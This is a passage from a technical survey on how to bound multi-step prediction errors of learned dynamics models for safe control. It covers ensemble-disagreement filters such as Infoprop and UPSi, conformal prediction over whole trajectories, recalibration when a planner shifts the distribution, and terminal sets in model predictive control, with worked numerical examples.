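In the example, $\Gamma = 0.5$. If the draw is 1.3, half of its distance from 1.1 counts as noise in the real system, so the distribution has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.005. Combined over all draws, the distribution again has a variance of 0.01. When the networks agree exactly, $\Gamma = 1$ and the draw determines the next state.

The entropy of this distribution, in bits, measures how much information about the real system is lost in one step. If we round positions to 0.01, the step in the example loses about 4.9 bits. If the networks disagreed by a tenth as much, it would lose about 2.0 bits.

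Infoprop stops a rollout if the loss in a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on the recorded data, which means the rollout has reached unfamiliar states. It also stops the rollout if the losses since the start add up to more than 100 times the 1st percentile on the recorded data, which means many small errors have accumulated. If a typical step loses four times that 1st percentile, the second rule stops the rollout after about 25 steps. In practice, Infoprop checks each state variable separately and stops the rollout as soon as one exceeds its limit.

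Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on a random walk, using an ensemble of deliberately tiny networks with two hidden neurons each. Over 100 steps, 1,000 Infoprop rollouts spread slightly more than 1,000 real ones, while trajectory sampling rollouts spread far more. The researchers also tested Infoprop on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a model trained on 120,000 steps. Its rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and matched the real data better than those of two earlier methods, which limited theirs to 10 or 11 steps.

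Longer and more accurate rollouts did not always help the policy. On a simulated humanoid, performance became unstable late in training even though the rollouts still matched the environment. The likely cause was overfitting in the network that estimates future rewards.

For a safety check, the stopping rule has a more basic gap, because the sum of losses omits the factor $L$ by which the dynamics scale earlier errors at each step. Two systems with the same loss at every step stop at the same time, even if one has $L = 0.9$ and the other $L = 1.2$. Over 25 steps, an initial error could shrink to 7% of its size in the first system and grow 95-fold in the second.

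### Too wide and too narrow at once

The random-walk result is compatible with the earlier finding that GP recursions can spread too little, even though both methods redraw the model's error at each step, because the two papers compare rollouts with different things. Frauenknecht and colleagues compare them with repeated runs of one real system, whose friction is the same every time. Hewing and colleagues compare them with every system consistent with the data, including systems with different friction.

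The system with a gain of 0.95 shows both effects. Let

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \theta + w_t,$$

where the noise $w_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the data leave the constant $\theta$ uncertain with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 as well. Assume that the ensemble is large and its members represent this uncertainty correctly. The long-run standard deviations are:

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation |
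|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the real system, with one fixed $\theta$ | 0.32 |
| Trajectory sampling, network redrawn at each step | 0.45 |
| Trajectory sampling, network kept for the rollout | 2.03 |

Resampling the network gives a spread that is 40% wider than the real system's randomness but less than a quarter of the uncertainty that remains given the data.

The right criterion for a rollout depends on its purpose. Realistic rollouts help a policy learn from simulated data, but a safety check needs rollouts that cover the real trajectory. If the true $\theta$ is 0.1, the real system settles around 2.0 with a spread of 0.32. An Infoprop rollout whose mean prediction uses $\theta = 0$ has the correct spread but is centered on zero, so it misses the real states almost entirely. Leaving out epistemic uncertainty is therefore safe only where the mean prediction has almost no error.

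### A safety filter that stays where the networks agree

The predictive safety filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues call UPSi is built on this condition. It uses Infoprop's combined prediction and requires every plan to stay in a "certain set" of states and actions, where the networks agree closely. The certainty score is the average of the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$,

$$g(x,u) = \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Gamma(x,u),$$

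where $p$ is the number of state variables. It is close to 1 when disagreement is negligible compared with the predicted noise, and close to 0 when disagreement dominates. The certain set contains the inputs with $g(x,u) \ge \xi$.

With one state variable, a threshold of $\xi = 0.9$ allows the networks to disagree by up to a third of the noise's standard deviation, and $\xi = 0.7$ allows about two thirds. Because the score is relative to the noise, on a very noisy system it can allow errors that may be large compared with the distance to a safety limit. Averaging the scores across state variables is another weakness. With four variables, three scores of 1 and one of 0 average 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 can admit an input for which the networks' predictions of one variable are useless.

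Within the certain set, the filter propagates an ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}(c_t, Q_t)$ that starts as a single point. The centre follows the combined mean, $c_{t+1} = \bar\mu(c_t, u_t)$. The new ellipsoid has to contain the sum of three parts:

$$\mathcal{E}(0, A_t Q_t A_t^\top) \,\oplus\, \mathcal{E}(0, \eta\bar\Sigma) \,\oplus\, \mathcal{E}(0, b_t^2 I).$$

The old ellipsoid, carried forward by the slopes $A_t$ of the model, gives the first part. The second covers the noise, which the method assumes to be bounded: once scaled by its standard deviations, its length never exceeds $\sqrt{\eta}$. The third is a ball for the linearisation error. If $r_t$ is the longest half-axis of the current ellipsoid, and the plan includes no feedback, its radius is

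$$b_t = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla\mu}\,r_t^2 + L_s\sqrt{\eta}\,r_t.$$

Here $L_{\nabla\mu}$ limits how quickly the slopes of the dynamics change, and $L_s$ limits how quickly the noise level changes with the state. The filter encloses the sum in a single ellipsoid by applying the formula from the GP method twice. A feedback controller that pulls the state towards the centre can make $A_t$ smaller, but it adds terms to $b_t$.

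The whole ellipsoid must satisfy the safety limits, and every state in it must also belong to the certain set. If the score changes by at most $L_g$ per unit of distance, it is enough that

$$g(c_t, u_t) \ge \xi + L_g r_t.$$

The paper instead requires a ball of radius $L_g r_t$ around the centre to lie in the certain set. This works if $L_g$ is at least 1 but can fail otherwise. Suppose the score is $1 - 0.1x$, so $L_g = 0.1$, and $\xi = 0.9$, so the certain set is $x \le 1$. With a centre of 0.9 and $r_t = 1$, the ball has a radius of 0.1 and just fits, but the ellipsoid reaches 1.9, where the score is 0.81. The inequality above follows directly from the paper's proof and avoids this failure.

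### What the proof leaves out

The theorem states that the ellipsoids contain the true state at every step, for every noise sequence within the bound. It involves no risk $\delta$, because the noise is bounded and the model error doesn't appear. The proof assumes that inside the certain set the model never underestimates the noise and its mean prediction has negligible bias.

A system with one state variable shows how much depends on the second assumption. There, the half-width follows

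$$r_{t+1} = a\,r_t + \sqrt{\eta}\,s + b_t,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $a = 1.2$, $\sqrt{\eta}\,s = 0.02$, $L_{\nabla\mu} = 1$ and a constant noise level, this is the same recursion as in the GP example that verified 8 steps. In that example, however, 0.02 was a bound on the model's error. Here it covers only the noise. If the mean prediction can also be wrong by 0.01, the constant has to be 0.03, and the controller can verify only 6 steps.

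Frauenknecht and colleagues note that the assumption typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. But the filter identifies the certain set by low disagreement between the networks, and an error they all share does not change their disagreement. The theorem shows how to propagate uncertainty correctly given an accurate model, but whether the model is accurate has to be tested empirically.

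A cart-pole test of the propagation used a five-network ensemble trained on 30,000 rollouts, the exact constants, noise with a known bound, a feedback controller and one starting state. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the ellipsoids, so the chance of leaving them is almost certainly below 0.01% for this start and plan. The model was very accurate by design, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

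### The three benchmarks

The benchmark version of the filter is simpler. It differs from the theorem in several ways:

- It propagates a covariance with the linearised Gaussian recursion, which adds variances and has no linearisation term. It then scales the result to get an ellipsoid.
- It sets $L_g = 0$, so only the centre of each ellipsoid has to be in the certain set.
- It treats the constraints as soft, which means that the optimiser may violate them at a high penalty.
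- It estimates the terminal set from earlier solutions, and the researchers advise checking by hand that this estimate is cautious enough.

It also leaves out the feedback controller. This alone wouldn't invalidate the ellipsoids, since the theorem covers plans without feedback, but they grow faster.

Adding variances makes the method much more sensitive to bias. Suppose the disagreement is 0.033, just within the threshold of 0.9, in the earlier system with a gain of 0.95 and noise of 0.1. The Gaussian recursion gives a long-run 99% range of ±0.82. If the mean prediction is off by 0.033 in the same direction at each step, the real system settles 0.67 away from the predicted centre and is outside the range 31% of the time. The theorem's recursion would give ±5.2 for noise bounded at the same level, which is easily wide enough to allow for this shift.

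The benchmarks compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter for ensembles that has no certainty constraint. Each method ran with eight random seeds on each task.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Horizon | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Threshold $\xi$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability inside the ellipsoid | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps without an admissible plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
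| Steps without an admissible plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| UPSi's average solve time, range over seeds | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

Training with UPSi led to fewer violations than training with XMPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and the policies earned similar rewards. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that model exploitation affects XMPSC more when there are more state variables. UPSi also intervened more often. On the drone, it changed between 81% and 100% of the actions in evaluation runs, although many of these changes may have been small.

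The 40% for the drone is the probability that all 12 variables lie inside the ellipsoid together. The ellipsoid extends 3.2 standard deviations in any single direction, so the predicted chance of crossing one particular limit is still below 0.1%. The pendulum's ellipsoid extends only 1.6 standard deviations, which allows a predicted risk of about 6% per limit and step. These settings came from a grid search, so they reflect what worked in training rather than a chosen level of risk.

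The solve times rule out real-time use on a drone. Even on the pendulum, the filter could run at most 25 times per second.

### Learning the filter inside the model

Dyna-SAuR avoids most of this computation by learning the filter in advance. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a second policy that splits the possible actions at each state into an allowed and a forbidden side. The filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

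This second policy learns only from Infoprop rollouts. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and inside the certain set. A rollout that leaves the safe region or the certain set ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A small additional penalty discourages unnecessary restrictions. The control policy then collects new data with the filter in place. Retraining on this data enlarges the certain set, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

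The expected discounted reward $V$ gives a lower bound on the average time until a failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma\left(\frac{1 - V(1-\gamma)}{2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ can be at most 100. A value of 50 implies an average of at least 138 steps. This assumes that $V$ is correct, and it applies to the model's dynamics. An average of 138 steps also allows some very early failures, so it is much weaker than a joint guarantee over a horizon.

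In tests with ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe learning methods. On a cart-pole whose goal lay at the edge of the allowed region, no seed had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR also handled the Walker, which most filters that guarantee safety cannot, although its certain set expanded less there and its performance stopped improving. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that the method gives no rigorous guarantee.

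### When the state is a compressed image

All these ensembles predict physical quantities such as positions and velocities. A robot that relies on a camera often uses a latent dynamics model instead. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Researchers have also used ensemble disagreement with these models, but it then measures how much the predicted latent states differ, while the safety limits apply to the physical world.

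In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement still tracks the error of a long rollout. They used the recurrent model behind the Dreamer family of learning agents on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement was the uncertainty estimate. To measure the error, they decoded the latent states into body positions and compared these with a simulation of the same actions over 50 steps.

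Some rollouts started from familiar states and others from the states with the highest disagreement. Position error grew during both. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In the others, it started high but soon fell to the same level, even as the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues propose that the model draws rollouts towards latent states that were common in training. The networks would then agree because they had plenty of data there, even though the real system is somewhere else. In their comparison, an ensemble for physical states instead produced unstable rollouts from unfamiliar states, and its disagreement was high. The evidence for the attraction comes from two-dimensional projections of the rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe the attraction as an observation, not a definitive finding.

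Such a model can look reliable but be badly wrong, like the earlier model that always predicted an upright pole. A filter that checks disagreement at each step would reject the first steps of such a rollout and accept the later, less accurate ones. The predicted rewards were also systematically too high, which biases a planner toward these trajectories.

### A slippery floor

Even one-step disagreement can miss a change in the physics. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a model that plans how to push a T-shaped block across a surface, using an encoder trained on general images and then frozen. They trained three predictors and added a probe that translates latent states into block positions, to compare the predictors' disagreement with physical error.

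Under normal conditions, one-step disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error, so it is a fair guide to which predictions are difficult. When disagreement was measured over an imagined rollout, as a planner would use it, the correlation fell almost to chance level. Khan and Šiljak also cite an audit by Vakalis of five predictors on a similar encoder. There, disagreement correlated at 0.678 with latent-space error when a trained policy chose the actions, but at only 0.027 when the actions were random.

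They then changed the simulated world partway through each of 200 rollouts and compared each with an otherwise identical rollout without the change. The predictors received real images at every step, so their inputs could reflect the change. "Surprise" is the gap between the predicted latent state and the one produced from the next image.

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
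| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step where it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Two steps after the shove, disagreement was still 26% below normal, even though the displaced block was visible in the input. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

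Altering the inputs showed that the cause was in the predictors. Their input includes the pusher's velocity as explicit numbers, and their predictions hardly depend on how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction would show up. A more diverse ensemble wouldn't help if every member's predictions depended so little on that response, because they would all share the resulting error.

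The study covers one task, and its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model. But short training is unlikely to explain their insensitivity to the block's response, because the released version of the model showed it too.

A GP would not have detected the slippery floor either, because a cart at the same position and speed has the same $\sigma$ on a dry rail as on an oiled one. The one-step theorems assume a fixed function $g$, so they don't apply after such a change. UPSi's certainty score has the same limitation as $\sigma$, because it also depends only on the state and the action.

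Surprise did respond to the slippery floor and the shove, because it compares predictions with what happened. But a controller can compute surprise only after a step, so it can't use it to reject a plan before the first action. After the step, the controller can stop relying on the model and switch to a fallback controller.

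## Measuring multi-step error directly

The methods so far start from a one-step model and work out how its errors could affect later predictions. The alternative is to measure how far whole predicted trajectories are from recorded ones. These measurements already include any accumulation or cancellation of errors, so they require no assumption about whether errors at different steps are independent.

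### Training a model for several steps

A direct multi-step predictor maps the current state and a sequence of $k$ actions to the state $k$ steps later. It never takes its own prediction as an input, so there is no error recursion.

Predicting many steps ahead directly makes the regression harder. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* notes that the function to learn is more nonlinear, has more inputs and takes more computation. The cart's one-step model has five inputs, but a model for step 20 has 24, four for the state and 20 for the pushes. If one step can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, 20 steps can stretch them by a factor of 38. Data that cover the one-step function well may therefore be far too sparse for the 20-step function.

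Another option is to keep the one-step model but train it on rollouts. Yin (2024), in *A Multi-Step Gaussian Process Learning Framework for Long-Horizon Vehicle Dynamics Prediction*, did this with a GP for a one-tenth-scale robot car. Standard training picks the kernel parameters that best explain single steps. Yin instead simulates many steps ahead during training and tunes the parameters so that those longer predictions fit the data. For a car slowing to a halt, the standard GP was accurate one step ahead but overconfident ten steps ahead, while the new one matched the data at both. Across the long-horizon tests, mean error fell by 19% and predicted variance by 90%. A controller using the new model completed ten simulated laps in a row without crashing.

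The drop in variance isn't evidence that the error bars are right. The predicted standard deviation falls to 32% of its old value, but the error falls only to 81%, so the typical error is now about 2.6 times as large relative to its error bar. If the old error bars were much too wide, this is an improvement. But if they were correct and the errors are normally distributed, a band of two standard deviations that used to contain 95% of the errors now contains about 56%. To find out which is true, we have to count how often new trajectories stay inside the band.

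### One score per trajectory

Conformal prediction does this counting and sets the width of the band accordingly. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain it for control engineers. Their main examples predict the paths of pedestrians, but the same procedure works for rollouts of a learned dynamics model:

1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
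2. Record $n$ new trajectories of $H$ steps. Roll out the model from each starting state with the recorded actions.
3. Give each trajectory one score, its largest scaled error over the horizon:
$$R_i = \max_{t=1,\dots,H} \frac{\|x_t^{(i)} - \hat x_t^{(i)}\|}{v_t}.$$
The scale $v_t$ reflects how large errors usually are at step $t$, and comes from separate data.
4. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest.
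5. For a new plan, put a ball of radius $q\,v_t$ around the predicted state at each step $t$.

With 199 calibration trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, $q$ is the 190th smallest score, since $200 \times 0.95 = 190$. Suppose this score is 1.3, and the scale is 0.05 at step 5 and 0.4 at step 20. The balls then have radii of 0.065 and 0.52.

If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it is at most $q$ with probability 190/200, or 95%. Because the score is a maximum over all steps, a score of at most $q$ means the true state is inside its ball at every step. This joint guarantee requires no kernel, norm bound or Lipschitz constant. It holds even if the model is poor, although $q$ will then be large.

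A simpler approach calibrates each step separately and divides $\delta$ among the steps with the union bound. This takes far more data, because the bound is infinite unless $n$ is at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$, with $\delta/H$ in place of $\delta$ if the risk is split. The table shows the minimum number of trajectories:

| Accepted risk $\delta$ | One score per trajectory | Split over 20 steps | Split over 50 steps |
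|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 399 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1,999 | 4,999 |

At the minimum, the bound at each step is the largest error in the data, so a single odd recording can determine it.

The scales $v_t$ matter because errors usually grow along the horizon. Without them, the last step would determine almost every score, and the first ball would be as large as the last. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) chooses the scales by optimisation to make the bound as tight as possible. Trajectories used to set the scales can't also be used for calibration, so this leaves less calibration data.

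They tested the method at $\delta = 0.05$ on simulated pedestrians, predicted 20 steps ahead, and on the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet, predicted 25 steps ahead. The regions contained the whole trajectory in 95.6% and 95.3% of cases, respectively. Splitting $\delta$ gave 99.5% and 99.3%, with larger regions. The difference in size was greater for the pedestrians, probably because their prediction errors had a longer tail and splitting $\delta$ sets the bound further into the tail. Lindemann and colleagues found that a much simpler choice of scales, the largest error at each step in 50 extra trajectories, gave the same coverage as the optimised scales and only somewhat larger regions.

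### What the 95% refers to

The probability is taken over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new trajectory. But an engineer calibrates once and then uses the result many times. For one particular set of 199 trajectories, the true coverage could be a little above or below 95%. If the scores have a continuous distribution, this coverage follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and it is below 95% for about 46% of calibration sets.

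We can fix this with a slightly larger bound. If we take the 196th smallest score instead of the 190th, coverage is at least 95% for more than 99% of calibration sets. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler formula based on a general inequality, but at the same confidence it produces a finite bound only with about 960 or more trajectories.

### Calibrating learned dynamics

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) used one score per trajectory for a latent dynamics model that parks a simulated car or a tractor with a trailer from overhead images. A second network translates the predicted latent states into positions and headings, and the score compares these with the true ones. Calibration therefore measures the error of the whole chain in physical units, which disagreement between latent predictions can't do. The experiments used 1,000 calibration trajectories with $\delta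 = 0.05$ and horizons of about five to six seconds.

The full controller had no violations in 288 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. When only the calibrated margins were removed from the safety check, unsafe runs returned in two of the three test settings, and the success rate with the trailer fell from 82.3% to 72.9%. A small error in the angle between tractor and trailer can move the trailer a long way, even if the predicted path is almost straight.

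The guarantee covers only one plan carried out to the end, but the controller in this test replans every 0.2 seconds. It also covers only errors in predicted motion, not mistakes in locating the obstacles.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the optimised trajectory score of Cleaveland and colleagues to learned dynamics. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead calibrates the one-step error of a latent model at a risk of $\delta/H$ and propagates the resulting sets. This approach can account for feedback during the plan, but it again requires more data, and the sets again grow from step to step.

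### When the planner changes the trajectories

The ranking argument requires the calibration trajectories and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The method treats each trajectory as one data point because successive steps of a single run aren't exchangeable.

A planner can break this assumption by using the bound. Suppose the calibration runs keep the cart near the middle of its rail, and the resulting radius is small. The planner then accepts as safe trajectories that go much closer to the end, where the rail is worn and the model is less accurate. These trajectories come from a different distribution than the calibration runs, even though the physics is the same.

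Choosing among many plans causes a related problem. Kim and colleagues' controller samples 3,840 candidates in each planning cycle with the trailer. If each had a 5% chance of leaving its tube, about 192 would leave, and model exploitation can lead the optimiser to pick one of these. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold for all candidates simultaneously, and that the chosen plan must itself satisfy exchangeability. That is a substantial assumption, because their calibration data used actions recorded from experts and controllers.

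In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) show how badly calibration can fail. They simulated a car with known dynamics and a pedestrian who moves away from it, while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian ignores the car. The target was 90% coverage over 50 steps, but coverage fell to nearly zero with a bound calibrated only once. Recalibrating after every episode and using the new radius directly also gave almost no coverage in the early episodes, because each new radius changed the car's plan and so the pedestrian's path. Coverage recovered only once the radius settled.

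The effect was weaker in a second test, where five other quadrotors replaced the pedestrian and every method avoided all collisions. The other quadrotors had learned to fly among cautious neighbours, so changes in the controller's plan hardly affected them.

### Recalibration with an allowance for the new plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the loop by adding a margin for the change in policy. After episode $j$, they compute $q_j$ from trajectories recorded under the current policy $\pi_j$, which here is a fixed sequence of actions. The next radius has to satisfy

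$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + D\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|,$$

where $D$ limits how far the other agents' paths can shift per unit of change in the actions. The new policy depends on the new radius, so the two have to be found together. If the policy changes by at most a known amount per unit of radius, and $\kappa$ is $D$ times that amount, there is an explicit solution for $\kappa < 1$. When $q_j$ is below the current radius, it is

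$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}.$$

In the quadrotor test, the first radius was 8 metres, the measured $q_0$ was 1.31 and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore $(1.31 + 4.8)/1.6$, or 3.82 metres, and by episode 5 it was about 1 metre. In the pedestrian test, this method kept its coverage at the target throughout, and its radius settled at 0.78. The methods that calibrated once had a radius of 0.54 and lost coverage.

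The guarantee applies to each episode separately. With high probability over the calibration data, the next policy is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the planner finds a solution, the first radius is already safe, and $D$ is valid. Since $D$ comes from Lipschitz constants, it can grow with the horizon as fast as the error recursion does. With $L = 1.2$ and actions that shift the next state by at most their own size, changing every action by 0.01 could move the state by 1.9 after 20 steps. The proof that the radius converges also requires $\kappa < 1/3$, so it doesn't cover the quadrotor test, even though the radius settled there.

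In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and derives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Convergence alone doesn't make the episodes before it safe. The extra margin in the other method is meant to keep those episodes safe.

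### Other repairs for a changed distribution

Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how much the distribution can change. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 0.03 between calibration and use. To guarantee 95% coverage in use, we need 98% on the calibration distribution, which means taking the 196th smallest of 199 scores. With a limit of 0.05, we would need 100%, and the bound becomes infinite. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this approach for traffic, where density or visibility may differ from the calibration data. The guarantee holds only if the change stays within the assumed limit, and a planner that moves to a new part of the state space can easily exceed a small limit.

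Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble those expected in use. It assumes that only the inputs have changed, not the relationship between inputs and outcomes. This assumption fits the cart well, since a new planner changes the starting states and pushes but not the physics. But computing the weights requires knowing how much more likely each input has become. If the planner chooses pushes that never occurred in calibration, reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

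Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the distribution. It adjusts the risk level after each outcome:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a failure lowers the level by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes offset one failure. In the long run, the bound fails about 5% of the time. After six failures in a row from the starting level, $\delta_t$ is negative and the bound is infinite, so the controller can't approve any plan.

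Earlier adaptive methods for safe control covered only one step. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) covers a whole horizon, for models that keep learning during operation. It scores predictions over the most recent horizon and uses the result to set the margin for the next one. Its coverage guarantee is still a long-run average. That guarantee is weak for a machine that can crash, because the method corrects its margin only after the bound has failed. With a 20-step horizon, the full score isn't available until 20 steps after the prediction.

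Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) account for the choice of plan in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. Their data points are planning problems, each with its own start, goal and obstacles. The score of a problem is the largest gap between predicted and true trajectories over all plans that solve it according to the model. A bound $q$ on this score therefore covers whichever plan the planner picks, however it searches. The planner then only has to keep the predicted path at least $q$ away from every obstacle.

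Computing this score exactly would require running every such plan on the real machine, so Natraj and colleagues use a finite selection. The planner may then choose a plan with a larger error than any in the selection, so the guarantee is only approximate. Calibration can also be dangerous, because the plans it runs are safe only according to the uncorrected model. The probability is an average over planning problems, so it doesn't apply to each task separately.

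### Failures that an average can hide

Even when exchangeability holds, a bound can have the guaranteed coverage and still fail on every trajectory that matters for safety. Suppose 4% of the cart's trajectories go near the end of the rail, the only place where the cart can run off, and the bound fails on all of them. If it holds for 99% of the others, the overall coverage is $0.96 \times 0.99$, or just over 95%, which still meets a 95% guarantee.

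Lindemann and colleagues note that a separate guarantee for each input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. One compromise is to divide trajectories into a few groups and calibrate each group separately. At $\delta = 0.05$, a finite bound for the group near the end of the rail requires at least 19 trajectories from that group. If only 4% of runs go there, collecting 19 takes about 475 runs in total. The alternative is to send the cart there deliberately, before the controller has a bound for that group.

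Dividing the score by the model's own uncertainty estimate, such as a GP's $\sigma$, widens the bound where the model is less certain. This helps if the estimate is large in the dangerous states. If the members of an ensemble share an error in those states, the bound there would be too narrow, and the overall coverage could still be 95%.

*Pixels to Proofs* fits an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states and requires every predicted set to stay inside it. This keeps plans away from states unlike the calibration data, but a rare dangerous state inside the ellipsoid still gets no more weight than any other.

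## Staying safe when only a short horizon can be verified

A plan that respects every limit for $H$ steps can still end in a state where breaking a limit at step $H+1$ is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. With time steps of 0.1 s, stopping takes 40 steps, but with a growth factor of 1.2 and a one-step error of 0.02, the accumulated error bound stays within a margin of 0.5 for only 9 steps.

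Suppose the controller can verify only 10 steps, or one second, and the car is 30 metres from a wall. A plan with no braking passes because the car covers only 20 metres in that second, but the car is already too close to stop in time. The controller first fails to find an acceptable plan when the wall is less than 17.5 metres away, which is the distance the car covers in one second of full braking. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at about 15 m/s.

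Computing time limits the horizon, as does growing uncertainty. A controller has to finish its calculations in real time, so it usually plans over a much shorter period than the task lasts (*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, 2026).

### Feedback inside the prediction

A prediction for a fixed action sequence assumes that the controller will ignore any deviation it observes along the way. In reality, a controller that sees the cart drift to the right can push it back. Koller and colleagues include such corrections in the prediction by planning a rule for each step instead of a fixed action:

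$$u_t = k_t + K(x_t - c_t).$$

Here $k_t$ is the planned action, $c_t$ is the centre of the predicted ellipsoid, and the feedback matrix $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state and the action. With this feedback, one step multiplies a small deviation by $A + BK$ instead of $A$, and $A + BK$ also replaces $A$ in the ellipsoid recursion.

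In the system $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, choosing $K = -0.3$ lowers the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.9. With the same one-step error of 0.02, the error bound then never exceeds 0.2, so the margin of 0.5 is enough for any horizon.

Feedback helps less when the dynamics are nonlinear, because the action varies with the state across the ellipsoid and the error terms have to cover both. With one state variable and one action, this replaces the half-width $r$ in those terms with $r\sqrt{1+K^2}$. The scalar ellipsoid example with a quadratic term allowed 8 steps. If an action of size $u$ shifts the next state by $u$, then $K = -0.3$ extends this to 18 steps, and $K = -0.6$ makes the half-width level off at about 0.06.

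The corrections use up control authority, since the planned action plus the largest possible correction must stay within the motor's limits. For a single action with limit $u_{\max}$, the condition is

$$|k_t| + \sqrt{K Q_t K^\top} \le u_{\max}.$$

Suppose the cart's feedback applies a corrective force of 20 per unit of position error, and the ellipsoid extends 0.1 in position. Corrections can then reach 2 in either direction, so the planned pushes have to stay between −3 and 3 instead of −5 and 5. The same trade-off applies to the braking car. If it reserves 1 m/s² of its braking for corrections, the plan can use only 4 m/s², and stopping takes 50 metres and 50 steps instead of 40 metres and 40 steps.

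Koller and colleagues found that feedback improved performance significantly in practice. They chose $K$ in advance because optimising it together with the planned actions was numerically difficult.

### Why replanning is not enough

Replanning is also a form of feedback, because each new measurement removes the uncertainty that built up in the old prediction. In the system with a growth factor of 1.2, the error bound for step 5 is 0.15 when the controller calculates it at step 0 and 0.02 when the controller recalculates it at step 4.

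However, knowing the state exactly doesn't help if every available action leads to a crash. The car 30 metres from the wall could replan a thousand times per second and still hit it. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that robust and stochastic MPC model uncertainty explicitly because frequent replanning alone doesn't provide every guarantee a controller needs.

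Lasting safety requires a safe plan at every replanning step, or recursive feasibility, and a condition on where each plan ends can provide this.

### Ending every plan in a terminal set

The controller accepts a plan only if the last predicted set lies inside the terminal set, $\mathcal{R}_H \subset \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$. In the 2018 version by Koller and colleagues, a backup controller must keep the system inside this set forever, using only permitted actions. The 2019 version lets the system leave the terminal set after entering it, as long as it stays within the safety limits $\mathcal{X}$.

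A larger terminal set lets the car drive faster. If the set contains only states in which the car is at rest, a 10-step plan can reduce the speed by at most 5 m/s, so the car can never exceed that speed. It is better to include every state from which full braking stops the car before the wall. At speed $v$, this requires a distance of at least $v^2/10$, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. A single verified step that ends in this larger set is enough, because the car is then certain to have room to stop and the rest of the braking manoeuvre needs no rollout.

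If the engineer knows only that the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s², the required distance at 20 m/s increases to 50 metres. The short plan is still sufficient, but the car has to stay further from the wall.

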